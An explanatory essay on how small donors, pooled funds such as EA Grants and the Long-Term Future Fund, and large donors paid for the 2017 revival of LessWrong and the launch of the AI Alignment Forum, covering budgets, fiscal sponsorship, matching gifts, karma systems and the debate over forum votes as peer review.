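# How small donors and pooled funds paid for AI safety's forums, camps and reading groups

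## Who could pay for a forum or a training camp in 2017

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, including the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Between 2017 and 2019, a few people built places where newcomers could learn about the field. They relaunched the discussion site LessWrong, opened the AI Alignment Forum for more technical writing, and started several reading groups and AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams of newcomers work on a project for some months. The projects began with small sums from individuals and from funds that pool many people's donations. After 2022, several of them turned to individual donors again.

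The field was tiny. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the website of the research group AI Impacts, estimated that organisations working explicitly on the risk from machine superintelligence spent $1.75 million in 2014 and about $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The largest research group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit outside any university, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. These numbers are rough. The industry share rests on a guess of $300,000 per researcher, and the estimates leave out computer scientists whose work might turn out to be relevant. But the field would still be very small if the numbers were off by a factor of two.

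The field was also hard to learn from outside. Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, wrote in a November 2024 fundraising appeal that in 2017 a newcomer basically could not learn enough from public texts to contribute, or needed more than 200 hours to do so. People picked up the core ideas by talking to a few researchers, mostly at MIRI or around Paul Christiano, who had his own research agenda. The 200-hour figure may be too high, since Lightcone was working from memory and asking for money on the grounds that it had fixed the problem. The general picture seems right for such a small field.

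### Why a forum earns almost nothing

Community infrastructure here means the forums, camps, courses, reading groups and venues that help people enter a field and work together, not the research itself. It is hard to sell, because a forum meant to help strangers learn a subject defeats its purpose if it charges them, and a camp for people still testing whether they suit the field can't expect much in fees.

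Advertising would cover only a small fraction of the more than $1 million a year that LessWrong costs. The site gets around 20 million page views a year, and Lightcone Infrastructure estimated that Google's advertising service would pay about $2 per thousand views for its audience, or $40,000 a year. A second calculation, using YouTube's rates and one ad for every six minutes of reading, gave about $30,000. Both figures are based on 2024 traffic. Activity on the site had grown four- or fivefold since 2017, so at the same rates advertising might have brought in something like $10,000 in the first year.

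Lightcone also estimated that buying advertisements to get the same kind of people to read or watch this material would cost between $4 million and $40 million a year. The upper end is generous because it prices each of the 20 million views as a $2 paid click, though only 3 million people account for those views and no advertiser pays repeatedly to reach a regular reader. Even so, a reader's attention costs much more to buy than it earns, and a donor who thinks the reading does some good can reasonably see a bargain in that gap.

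The benefits of a forum or a training camp take years to appear and are hard to trace back to it. Lightcone estimates that people who become active contributors to LessWrong usually do so three or four years after first reading it, following a lot of conversation in person. A donor in 2017 would therefore have waited until about 2020 to see the first results, and by then the new contributors would also have gone to workshops, read other sites and made friends in the field, any of which could have been responsible. Whoever paid for a forum or a camp had to rely on judgement because there were no results to measure yet.

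### Four kinds of payer

A small donor gives anything from a few dollars to some tens of thousands and has no staff to evaluate projects. Small donors give because they use the forum, attended the camp, know the organiser or were persuaded by a public appeal. The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 *Effective Altruism Grants project update* held that they "rarely have time or expertise to evaluate many small projects". That is surely true of many projects, but a donor who has used one project every week for years may know more about it than any professional. Lightcone Infrastructure made this argument on its own behalf, preferring support from its users to "large philanthropists giving through long chains of deference".

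Large individual donors give roughly $100,000 or more, in their own name or through an adviser. The most frequently mentioned are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. These donors have no committee to convince, so they can decide after a single conversation, and one gift can cover much of a project's budget for the year. Buterin and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, when its budget was falling to about $3 million. Such donations rise and fall with asset prices. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2017 as a great year for cryptocurrency, which led people who had become rich from it to donate to MIRI.

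A pooled fund collects gifts from many donors for a cause they have picked, and appointed managers choose which projects receive grants.

Large foundations employ people to investigate grants and write up the case for them, usually with the fortune of one family behind them. In AI safety the largest has been Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, decides whether to pay them, so a project has to get past two sets of people. The investigation is expensive too. One Open Philanthropy employee guessed that each grant took 13 to 75 hours of staff time. At the £56 or so an hour at which the Centre for Effective Altruism valued its own staff, that comes to between £730 and £4,200, which is less than 1 per cent of a £500,000 grant but somewhere between 7 and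 42 per cent of a £10,000 one. (Hours do rise somewhat with the size of a grant, though not in proportion.)

### Effective altruism and its two new programmes

Most of these funders had some tie to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. Part of the movement came to see risks from AI as among the most important things to work on. In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose mission is to build the movement, opened two programmes that mattered for small AI safety projects.

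The Centre for Effective Altruism launched EA Funds in February 2017 and likened it to mutual funds for giving (*EA Funds beta launch*). Donors chose among global health, animal welfare, the long-run future and the effective altruism movement, and experts decided where the money went within each area. The fund for the long-run future became the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), later a frequent source of small grants in AI safety. In *Introducing the EA Funds* (2017), the Centre hoped that ordinary donors acting together could become a "people's foundation" with as much influence as a major foundation.

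However, the people's foundation began with managers who all worked for existing institutions, either Open Philanthropy or the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Centre was open about this, and thought that a gift that merely added to Open Philanthropy's giving in an area would still be a great outcome. Nick Beckstead managed both of the funds that could plausibly have paid for a forum or a camp. He was also a trustee of the Centre, and Open Philanthropy (2017) lists him as the investigator of its $2.5 million grant to the Centre that year. He therefore had a fair chance of being involved in funding a small project, whichever of these sources the money came from.

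EA Grants followed in June. *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, offered individuals up to £100,000 each from a total of £500,000, on the grounds that few donors were paying directly for small projects. One commenter under the announcement recalled that EA Ventures, an earlier attempt to find donors for such projects, had failed mainly for lack of money. EA Grants started with money from one large donor.

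Demand was far greater than the staff expected. They received 722 applications, rejected 413 on a first reading, interviewed 63 candidates and allocated £369,924 to the 22 they chose. Of that, £60,000 went to LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of the site. The work took about 740 staff hours, not counting follow-up. The Centre for Effective Altruism calculated that it had distributed £600 for each hour of work, compared with perhaps £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. It thought the extra labour worthwhile because these projects were too small for a foundation to notice, and it guessed, before any of them had finished, that about a quarter would not have happened without the grant. The assessors knew many of the strongest applicants, and one assessor was himself an applicant, though his colleagues kept him out of the discussion of his own case. The Centre reopened the programme in 2018 (*EA Grants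 applications are now open*) but later closed it and now sends applicants to EA Funds (*Effective Altruism Grants*).

### Fiscal sponsorship

Tax law was another obstacle. A new forum or camp is often just a few people with a website, and under American tax law, as the IRS explains in *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions*, donors can deduct gifts to qualified organisations but not to individuals. People who took EA Grants money directly also had to treat it as personal income.

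A project with no charity of its own usually gets round this by using a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and accounts for money on the project's behalf. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common forms. Under the comprehensive form, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, which employs its staff and owns its assets. The sponsor typically keeps 10 to 15 per cent of donations in return for services such as payroll and accounts. Under the lighter form, the project stays separate, and the sponsor receives the gifts and passes them on as grants for a fee of about 4 to 9 per cent. In both cases the sponsor has legal control of the money until it is spent or granted, and it has reason to refuse some requests because it can lose its own charitable status if it supervises badly.

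LessWrong 2.0 started this way, as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that ran workshops on reasoning. Its team eventually moved to Lightcone Infrastructure, a separate charity.

### One gift of $1,000

If an American programmer itemises her deductions and pays 30 per cent tax on her last dollar of income, a $1,000 gift to help people enter AI safety costs her $700 after tax relief. From the 2026 tax year, people who don't itemise can also deduct up to $1,000 in cash gifts.

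If a donor gives $1,000 directly to a camp through a fiscal sponsor that charges 10 per cent, the camp has $900 to spend. The donor chooses the project, and the organisers decide how to spend the money within limits that the sponsor can enforce. Nobody else checks the donor's choice, so a camp could receive the money only because a friend of the donor runs it.

A donor who gives through a pooled fund chooses the cause and leaves the choice of project to the fund's managers. From 2017 until its managers announced its closure in August 2026, the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was about $42,000, so her $1,000 would have covered roughly a fortieth of one, probably to someone she had never heard of. EA Funds, which launched a successor that month, argued that donors should want a fund to choose for them because, acting alone, they mostly hear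 about organisations with communications staff, which tend to need their money least. EA Funds has an interest in saying so, but Giving What We Can, in *Effective Altruism Funds*, also prefers pooled funds for catastrophic risks, where impact is hard to measure, though it noted that it had not yet evaluated the successor. A donor to a fund relies on the judgement of particular people. The LTFF's managers took that seriously enough to close the fund when they left instead of handing its name to a new team, as EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains.

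With a matching gift, a funder promises to add a set percentage to what others donate. Until the end of March 2026, AI Safety Camp had such an offer from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants, mainly of Tallinn's money, after several evaluators have ranked the applicants. The offer added a dollar for every dollar donated, with up to $50,000 still available, once the donor had emailed a receipt so that SFF could confirm the gift was eligible. The programmer's $1,000 would bring the camp another $1,000. SFF had already chosen the camp and decided how much it was willing to add, so her gift determined only whether the camp collected $1,000 of that amount.

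A large funder can also match gifts to a pooled fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $2 for every $1 that the public gave to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million over six months, which would turn the programmer's $1,000 into $3,000. The fund's managers would still choose the grants. The foundation wanted the fund to depend less on its own opinion, so it let other people's gifts determine how much it paid and excluded the very largest funders from the match. According to Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, whose comments EA Funds published with the offer, the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to other grants in the foundation's portfolio for the long-term future. The programmer would therefore probably have moved $2,000 from one part of that portfolio to another, which is a good deal of influence for $1,000 but doesn't raise another $2,000 for the cause.

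Neither the number of donors nor the size of the grants shows whether many small gifts or a few rich individuals and committees paid for these forums, camps and reading groups. A hundred people who give $100 each supply 1 per cent of what Buterin gave Lightcone in one year. The £60,000 grant for LessWrong 2.0 was small by a foundation's standards, but three employees of a charity chose it from 722 applications, and the money came from a single large donor.

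## The revival of LessWrong in 2017

The £60,000 from EA Grants went towards reviving LessWrong, which many of its old regulars had given up on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, opened the site in March 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. He republished essays there from an earlier blog, arranged in series known as the Sequences, and regulars expected newcomers to know them before joining in. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another leading contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. Posts on LessWrong became fewer and worse, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site.

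Oliver Habryka, who led the rebuild, later estimated that activity in 2016 was about 25 per cent of its peak. He gave the figure in a 2024 appeal on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. He dated the peak to 2015, but according to the EA Forum's account, activity had already fallen to a fraction of its earlier level by then. A fall of about three quarters is still plausible.

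### Old code and nobody in charge

LessWrong ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code from about 2009. According to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (2017), which introduced the new site to its first testers, almost every developer who tried to work on the old code gave up. One experienced web developer wanted to add a single page where administrators could see who had voted on a comment. After four to six hours of reading the code, the developer gave up because the job looked likely to take another 10 to 15 hours.

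Moderators badly needed that page because they could do little besides delete comments and ban accounts. One banned user kept returning under new names and used extra accounts, some of which never posted, to downvote people he disliked. The moderators couldn't detect the accounts that never posted or reverse their votes, and a former moderator estimated that he could replace a banned account in about ten seconds.

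It was also unclear who could decide to fix any of this. Yudkowsky had left but still seemed to own the site, MIRI had a say in it, and a company called Trike Apps hosted it. Matthew Graves, a long-standing user who posts as Vaniver, had taken on organising improvements. He found that some people felt entitled to design changes and others to spend money, but nobody felt entitled to do both, and both groups had more important things to do.

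Graves said the difficulty had always been finding someone to do the work, not paying for it. He guessed that the necessary changes would take 100 hours at $100 an hour, or $10,000. Another programmer replied that an employer who can't find anyone is usually offering too little. His own estimate, which proved much more accurate, was $100,000 or more, and he was willing to rewrite the whole site himself for about that much, as a year's full-time work.

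### Salamon's argument for a single conversation

In late 2016, Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) made the case for reviving LessWrong. She argued that the world faced a deadly puzzle and would need extraordinarily good thinking to survive it, and that a small community of aspiring rationalists and effective altruists had a real chance of helping. She admitted that the second claim sounded like hubris, but thought the community's track record now gave it some support.

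To help, these people would have to make cumulative progress together on technical problems in AI safety, on the wider world in which those problems arise, and on their own habits of thought. Salamon argued that this is easier in a single conversation, where people reply to each other, share a vocabulary, build on arguments the group has already accepted, and take notice when someone points out an error. It helps a great deal if everyone can assume that everyone else has read the same set of texts.

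LessWrong had once been the community's common meeting place, and nothing had replaced it. Good writing still appeared on scattered blogs and on Facebook, but five people from the community who met could not assume they had all read any particular post. A writer could ignore strong evidence against their view without anyone calling them out. Salamon concluded that the community should rebuild a common meeting place if it could, on LessWrong or elsewhere.

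The later steps in the argument are more convincing than the first two. Someone who doubts that this community was especially likely to save the world can still accept that a young field will lose and repeat its arguments if it publishes them in places nobody can search. It's less clear that the field needs a single website. Academic fields have many journals, connected by citations and textbooks. Habryka likened the community to a physics with no journals and a single textbook about ten years old. That comparison seems to mean mainly that the community needed an archive and a way to add to its canon, which a single site can provide but so can other arrangements.

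Salamon's argument explains why people who worried about AI would pay for a forum on reasoning in general. EA Grants classed the project as support for the effective altruism community, not as work on the long-term future.

### Alexander's doubts and Habryka's reply

In August 2017, Alexander explained why he didn't expect a revival to succeed. In his view, Yudkowsky had made decision theory, self-help and metaphysics feel like parts of one philosophy, but when other people wrote about them, they seemed like unrelated hobbies. Yudkowsky could also be unusual without seeming like a crank, which few of his successors managed, so readers complained that posts were either dull or mad. The subjects also attracted actual cranks. The audience ranged from accomplished engineers to confused teenagers, and little appealed to both.

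Alexander also complained about how the site worked. It had a norm against discussing politics, but nobody had spelled it out or enforced it well. It had one section for important posts and another for casual ones, and most people were too nervous to use the first. LessWrong therefore got a reputation as a bad place to post. The better writers left, newcomers made up more of the site's users, and the reputation got worse. Alexander worried that every plan for a revival aimed to break this cycle and ignored the problems that had started it.

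Habryka replied that he had spent about as much time on the earlier problems as on the later ones. He compared new members to undergraduates, who say naive things about their subject and learn when someone explains their mistakes. Any intellectual community that keeps admitting beginners will produce a lot of bad writing, so he wanted a site that let people write badly without making everyone read it. He also named several people who could write sensibly about the subjects Yudkowsky had covered, including Salamon, Carl Shulman and Sarah Constantin.

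Filters address the complaint about cranks and teenagers well, but they address the complaint about Yudkowsky's absence less well, because they can promote good essays without making them fit together. The team seems to have felt his absence too, since it asked to publish his new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site in October 2017 to draw readers back.

Habryka was probably too optimistic about how fast beginners improve. He concluded from interviews with leading commenters in 2017 that people took three to six months to feel comfortable commenting often and six to eight months to feel comfortable posting often. The team later estimated a far longer period of three or four years. The interviews covered people who had already succeeded, and the shorter figures may not include months of silent reading beforehand.

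### The rebuild

Graves had been trying to organise a new LessWrong since 2015, but he lacked some of the skills and never had time to make it his main job, as he explained in *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* (2017). He also lost some months hoping that Arbital, another website project in the same community, would solve the problem. Habryka joined in 2017 and did most of the work from then on.

By September, Habryka and Ben Pace were working on the site full-time, and Raymond Arnold was doing web development part-time. MIRI supplied some of Graves's time. Eric Rogstad helped with the architecture, and Harmanas Chopra worked on the voting system and interviewed users. Graves now had clear authority over the site, because Salamon had proposed him as "benevolent dictator for life" and the people with a claim on the site had agreed.

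The team wrote new software with current, well-documented tools instead of repairing the Reddit copy. Habryka said a feature that would previously have taken three weeks of permissions and a new contractor now took him an afternoon to add. A new post would appear first on its author's own page, where only followers and people browsing all new posts would see it. Moderators or trusted users could then promote it to the front page. Authors could also moderate discussions under their own posts, which was meant to win back writers who had left to run their own blogs.

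Votes on LessWrong give the author points called karma. Under the new system, a vote's weight was the base-5 logarithm of the voter's own karma, so a person with 25 points cast votes worth 2 and a person with 625 points cast votes worth 4. Habryka was also experimenting with a more ambitious scheme, "eigenkarma", in which a user's standing depends on how much trusted users upvote them. This definition is circular, but the scores can be calculated much as Google ranks web pages, by giving everyone a starting score and repeatedly recalculating all the scores from one another until they settle. One reader warned that a person could open many accounts and have them vouch for each other, and suggested tracing all trust back to a few named users.

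To moderate the site, the team planned to recruit a large group of trusted users, the "Sunshine Regiment", who could hide comments or temporarily suspend heated threads. Full moderators would be able to cancel an abusive user's votes and see an account's IP address.

A reader who worked outside the community asked whether the team had tested any of this on people it might want to attract, such as national security officials or synthetic biologists. The reader thought names like "Sunshine Regiment" would put them off. Habryka answered that online communities fail more often by being boring than by being strange. The reader pointed out that this didn't address the main question, which was whether the team was building a site for existing members or for the people it hoped would join.

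The open beta began on 20 September 2017 at a temporary address. Graves had promised that established users would decide whether the new site should take over the main address, and in March 2018 he held a vote among users who had at least 1,000 karma the previous September. Of the 376 eligible users, 102 voted to move and 15 against, according to the *LW migration announcement* (2018). Turnout was 31 per cent, and 87 per cent of voters favoured the move. The new site took over the main address on 22 March.

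The vote gave the team something of a mandate, but voters couldn't choose to keep the old site going. *Leaving beta* (2018) explained that Trike Apps was struggling to keep the old code secure and wanted to stop maintaining it, and that a vote against moving would probably turn LessWrong into a static archive. One voter wanted the team to fix the new comment editor first and complained that there was no option to "migrate later".

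### What $90,000 could buy

The project's first budget was $90,000. EA Grants supplied $80,000 and Rogstad, who was also helping with the code, gave $10,000. The EA Grants money came as £58,825 to Habryka and £5,150 to Pace, whose grant could also cover other community projects. Together the two grants were worth about $83,000, which explains why people quoted slightly different totals. CFAR was the project's legal home.

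At the $100 an hour Graves had expected to pay a freelancer, $90,000 would buy 900 hours, or a little over five months of full-time work. The programmer who disagreed with him thought somebody with the right skills cost about $10,000 a month including taxes, so the money would last nine months. Split between Habryka and Pace, it came to $45,000 each for a year, with nothing left for payroll taxes, hosting or anyone else's time.

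A commenter under the Centre for Effective Altruism's report on the grants thought £60,000 sounded like a lot and struggled to imagine what the team would spend it on. Another commenter guessed the job could take one or two person-years. A member of the team replied that Reddit's original code took at least ten person-years. The team had so far put in about one person-year and had built less than half of what it planned.

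At $10,000 a month, the year of programming the team had already done would have cost $120,000, more than its entire budget. The project could start on $90,000 because Habryka and Pace were willing to work for much less than programmers usually earn and several others helped part-time. Most people EA Grants supported likewise asked for a living wage at or below what non-profits normally pay. The salary Habryka and Pace gave up was probably worth more than Rogstad's gift and may have been worth more than the grant.

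### Who paid from 2018 to 2021

The next large sum came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a non-profit that supports organisations working on risks to human survival. In February or March 2018 it gave CFAR $100,000 to develop LessWrong 2.0, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on BERI's own activity reports. Jaan Tallinn had given about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, so the $100,000 was probably his money. BERI had separately given CFAR $800,000 in January 2018 to help it buy a permanent venue. Salamon joined BERI as a volunteer in April 2018 to run a new community project, so the people giving and receiving this money knew each other well.

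LessWrong's funding in 2019 is less clear. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) round distributed $875,150 among 21 recipients, including an unrestricted $150,000 to CFAR. Nothing shows that LessWrong received any of the money. Habryka, who ran LessWrong, was by then one of the fund's managers and helped decide who got grants, within two years of applying for small grants himself.

The same problem affects all the money that reached the team through CFAR. Unless a donor or funder named LessWrong, a gift could have paid for workshops, the venue or the forum, and CFAR's total income doesn't show which. In 2021 the team became Lightcone Infrastructure and took on other projects, so even gifts to the team after that didn't necessarily pay for LessWrong.

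The size of the team gives a rough idea of how much funding is unaccounted for. Habryka, Pace and Arnold were doing most of the work by March 2018, and Habryka later said he had hired about one person a year. If the team averaged four people from 2018 to 2021, it would have needed about $1 million at $60,000 per person per year, or $1.9 million at $120,000. BERI's $100,000 covers at most about a tenth of that. Most of the rest must have come from other large gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, or from a great many small ones.

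Small donors gave little of the money that clearly went to LessWrong in the first year. EA Grants, BERI and Rogstad provided $190,000 between them, of which Rogstad gave $10,000, or about 5 per cent. The rest came through institutions that depended on one or two wealthy people. Rogstad was also helping to build the site, so he was hardly a typical member of the public.

### Did people come back?

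The early results were mixed. *Data analysis of LW* (2019), by a member of the team, found that the number of people posting each month had returned to about 75 per cent of its historical level. More new users were voting and reading while logged in than at any time in the old site's history. The typical post was about 1,000 words long, twice as long as on the old site. But far fewer people commented than before, and most measures had hardly grown since the launch.

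The site attracted new people but didn't keep many of them. About 30 per cent of new users came back in the month after signing up, much as before, but the share still returning after three months had fallen from around 20 per cent to 5 per cent. The analyst had only looked at this quickly and had little confidence in the numbers. The median user visited on two or three days a month, compared with four or five in the years up to 2014. In the discussion of *History of LessWrong* (2018), a set of graphs made by a user, Habryka's team accepted that the relaunch had a relatively minor effect on the number of comments.

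The 2019 analyst argued that a site that gave its users enough value should grow without deliberate effort, and inferred that LessWrong wasn't yet doing so, which was a fair reading at the time. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, had bet Habryka that the revival would fail, and he too found the results ambiguous for the first year or two. He conceded the bet in 2021. That year Nuño Sempere, who evaluated several organisations focused on the long-term future, also concluded that the community had recovered from its decline.

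Habryka reported in 2024 that most measures of activity had risen three- to ninefold since 2018. If the site had started from a quarter of its old peak, that growth would put it between three quarters of that peak and a little over twice that peak. This estimate is rough because the site was already busier in 2018 than in 2016 and the measures grew at such different rates.

It's hard to say how much of this the rebuild caused. Public interest in AI rose sharply after 2022, and Habryka described an overwhelming volume of writing about AI and an influx of people who joined mainly because of it. Almost any forum where people already discussed AI would have gained from that. The strongest evidence that the rebuild mattered is that the old site was close to becoming an archive, which couldn't have taken in new writers. Without the rebuild, some of the discussion would presumably have moved to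 blogs and social media.

The older figures have technical problems as well. The team logged everyone out in March 2018, and people who only read the site had no reason to log back in, so they dropped out of the counts of registered readers. Some old members opened new accounts at the relaunch, so they looked like newcomers. The 2019 analysis also left out readers without accounts, who generated more than ten times as many views as logged-in readers.

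Page views also don't show whether anybody learned anything. Habryka hid the number of views on each post because, in some subjects, the most viewed posts were predictably not the ones he considered good. His 2024 appeal relied more on testimony. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, said that an explanation of Paul Christiano's research on the site was a major reason he came to work on that research. This is much closer than page views to what donors hoped for, though Habryka picked the examples himself while asking for money.

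### Other forums use the code

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism needed new software for its discussion site, the EA Forum. Trike Apps also hosted that site and was going to stop at the end of the year. The Centre considered using an off-the-shelf product, repairing the old code and building a new system, but chose LessWrong's software because LessWrong's team had already spent a year on the same problem for a similar community. It planned to change the software as little as possible and contribute its improvements back to LessWrong, so that people who knew the code would still do most of the maintenance. The main risk was that the software was new and had no large company and few outside contributors supporting it.

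The Centre had paid for much of the early work through EA Grants, and it recovered some of the grant's value by getting a forum it would otherwise have had to build or buy. The Progress Forum and a forum for Sam Harris's meditation app, Waking Up, later used the software too, but LessWrong's own traffic doesn't include visits to any of these other forums.

One commenter on the Centre's plan worried about two related communities sharing a voting system. If karma was distorting people's motives on LessWrong in ways nobody had noticed, much as likes do on Facebook, the commenter feared it would do the same on the EA Forum. In the version the Centre adopted, a member with 1,000 karma could cast a strong vote worth 6 points, while a newcomer's was worth 1. In 2018 the LessWrong team used the same software to open the AI Alignment Forum, where far fewer people could post.

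## The AI Alignment Forum and prizes for writing

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2017, newcomers to the field still depended on conversations with a few researchers. The researchers were less isolated, but they worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few universities, wrote on separate blogs, and often couldn't tell which arguments the others already knew.

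### MIRI's earlier forum

MIRI had already built a website for part of this discussion, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. It grew out of a closed email group on decision theory and opened to the public in March 2015 after some months of private use, according to MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). *New forum for MIRI research* explained that MIRI wanted it separate from LessWrong because academics who followed a link to the decision theory posts there wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

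The forum's scope was narrow and mathematical. *Welcome, new contributors!* listed topics such as how an agent can trust a modified version of itself, and why a machine might resist its developers' attempts to correct its goals. Moderators could close discussions of general machine learning, effective altruism or non-technical philosophy. Outsiders could only post links to work they had published elsewhere. Once one member liked a link, other members could reply to it, and a second like made it public. Outsiders who posted a few good pieces could expect an invitation to join.

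One LessWrong user objected to a safety forum that excluded most of machine learning. He argued that theory and practice usually advance together, and that proofs about idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power might be irrelevant to the machines people build. A researcher who used the forum replied that the problem was probably easier to solve with unlimited computing power, so it made sense to start there. The researcher added that a post on whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome.

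By 2018 the organisers wanted a broader site. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018) described MIRI's mathematical approach as one of several paradigms whose researchers should be talking to each other. The old site was also awkward to maintain and hard for new researchers to join.

### How the Alignment Forum works

The LessWrong team began a closed test of the forum in July 2018 and launched it on 29 October. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) promised to import everything from MIRI's forum and redirect its old addresses. The team had also arranged for researchers to write three introductory series, to appear at about one post a day. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, compiled *Value Learning*, and Paul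 Christiano set out his research agenda in *Iterated Amplification*.

Only 50 to 100 members could post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum. Everything they wrote there also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. The two sites shared accounts and a database, so the forum was in effect a filtered view of LessWrong.

A student with no connections in the field can publish a post about alignment on LessWrong. If a member of the Alignment Forum promotes it, the post also appears on the forum, and she can then answer comments on it, earn karma and vote on what others write there. If members keep promoting her work and voting for it, the software recommends her to the moderators as a possible member.

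The forum has its own karma, so votes from ordinary LessWrong readers don't affect the scores that researchers see there. LessWrong shows both a combined score and a smaller one from the forum, so its readers can see when specialists and the public rate a post differently.

In August 2021 the team gave non-members a more direct way to get their work onto the forum. *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) explained that they could now submit a post and get a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if it was rejected. The post would appear on LessWrong in the meantime. Full membership was still hard to get. Even people who did excellent alignment work for a living could expect an offer only after several members had become excited about their writing, partly because every member could promote other people's posts.

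By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, or roughly two posts and nine comments a day. The team still put the membership at 50 to 100, so most contributors' work had probably reached the forum through promotion. In a survey during the test, 34 of the first users predicted that they would together write about one post and three comments a day. The forum turned out to be busier than that, though the later totals include many other people.

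### Who paid for it

At the launch, the team thanked BERI, EA Grants, Nick Beckstead, Matt Wage and Eric Rogstad for the support that led to the forum. BERI, EA Grants and Rogstad had also paid to rebuild LessWrong. Wage was a financial trader known for giving away a large part of his income. Beckstead's support could have been his own money, a grant he had arranged through Open Philanthropy or EA Funds, or advice. MIRI helped with the work.

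The team gave no figures, and the forum doesn't seem to have had its own budget. It can't have cost much to start. Habryka, Ben Pace, Raymond Arnold and Jim Babcock built it. If all four had worked on nothing else from the start of July to the end of October, at $10,000 a month each, the bill would have been $160,000. But they were reusing software they had already written, were also running LessWrong, and probably earned less than that.

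The two sites shared a team and a database, so anyone who gave money for one also paid for the other. This was efficient, but a donor who cared only about technical research couldn't fund the Alignment Forum alone. People who gave because they liked LessWrong's essays on reasoning were also funding something close to the field's journal, perhaps without realising it. The forum's survival depended on the team's fundraising, so alignment researchers who were happy with it could still lose it if donors lost interest in LessWrong.

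### What readers and writers got from it

Shah wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". He was partly rating his own work, since he had compiled one of the three introductory series, though the low score suggests he wasn't inflating it. Lightcone estimated that by 2020 a newcomer could find a workable route into the field by spending 20 to 30 hours on the best posts, compared with 200 hours in 2017. If both estimates are right, the reading time fell by about nine tenths in three years.

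Beginners still had trouble finding the right 20 hours of reading. In 2020 people commonly told them to read everything on the Alignment Forum, which was bad advice because the posts had no order and most required knowledge of the others. One reader who became interested in late 2021 started with *Embedded Agency* because it came first on the official reading list. The reader found it a confusing introduction but later came to appreciate the series. Shah, who already knew the field, credited the same series with finally giving him some understanding of MIRI's research. The forum probably helped people already close to the field more than complete beginners.

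The forum also gave researchers a reason to write up their ideas. Christiano had his own blog but published *What failure looks like*, one of his most influential essays, only on the Alignment Forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI said LessWrong had made him more willing to polish and publish dialogues that had previously been private. Lightcone believes that most of the good alignment research on its sites would never have appeared without them, but this is hard to check. Christiano could have posted his essay on his blog, where fewer researchers would have seen and answered it, so in his case the forum may have provided an audience more than a reason to write.

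### Members in place of reviewers

The team hoped the forum could do some of the work of journals and conferences, and described members' votes as a kind of "peer review". One LessWrong user disliked the idea from the start because only people the moderators had approved would get special votes and marks beside their posts.

Other users later raised a more serious objection. If high-status researchers decide what counts as good research, and people gain status by doing research they approve of, the group can keep endorsing the same ideas whether or not they are right. Votes and promotions also mainly show that members find a post interesting. The team even treated a lively discussion among members on LessWrong as a sign that a post belonged on the forum. Members can vote for a post without checking whether its argument works, which is a referee's job.

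The team could reply that its system was fast and open. A rejected post stays on LessWrong, where anyone can read it and argue with it, while a paper that a journal rejects may go unread for months. Promotion also let in far more people than the membership figures include. This answers the complaint about exclusion well, but it doesn't show that anyone checks the work.

Researchers disagreed about how much checking went on. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts*, one doubted that commenters on either site engaged well with details, or that most knew enough machine learning to judge a technical paper. Another said he had written several technical reviews as comments in the previous six months. But he gave most of his feedback privately, usually on papers, and guessed that making it public would be perhaps ten times as much work.

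In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed posts themselves to explore what peer review for alignment might look like. Others have since planned a separate Alignment Journal, with philanthropic funding, an editorial board and advisers who include Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. They presumably don't think forum votes can do the same job as a journal.

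### The forum by 2026

Lightcone was still running the forum as 2026 began, and researchers were still using it. In December 2025, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) posted *Announcing* there, inviting applications for a five-day conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University. Its topic was the mathematics of agency, which had been the subject of the old MIRI forum.

From mid-2021 the team put much of its effort into offices and event space and gave less attention to teaching. About a year and a half after the 2021 guide appeared, readers were complaining that its reading list was out of date. One later pointed out that it had nothing on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. A member of the team agreed and said he had been meaning to fix it.

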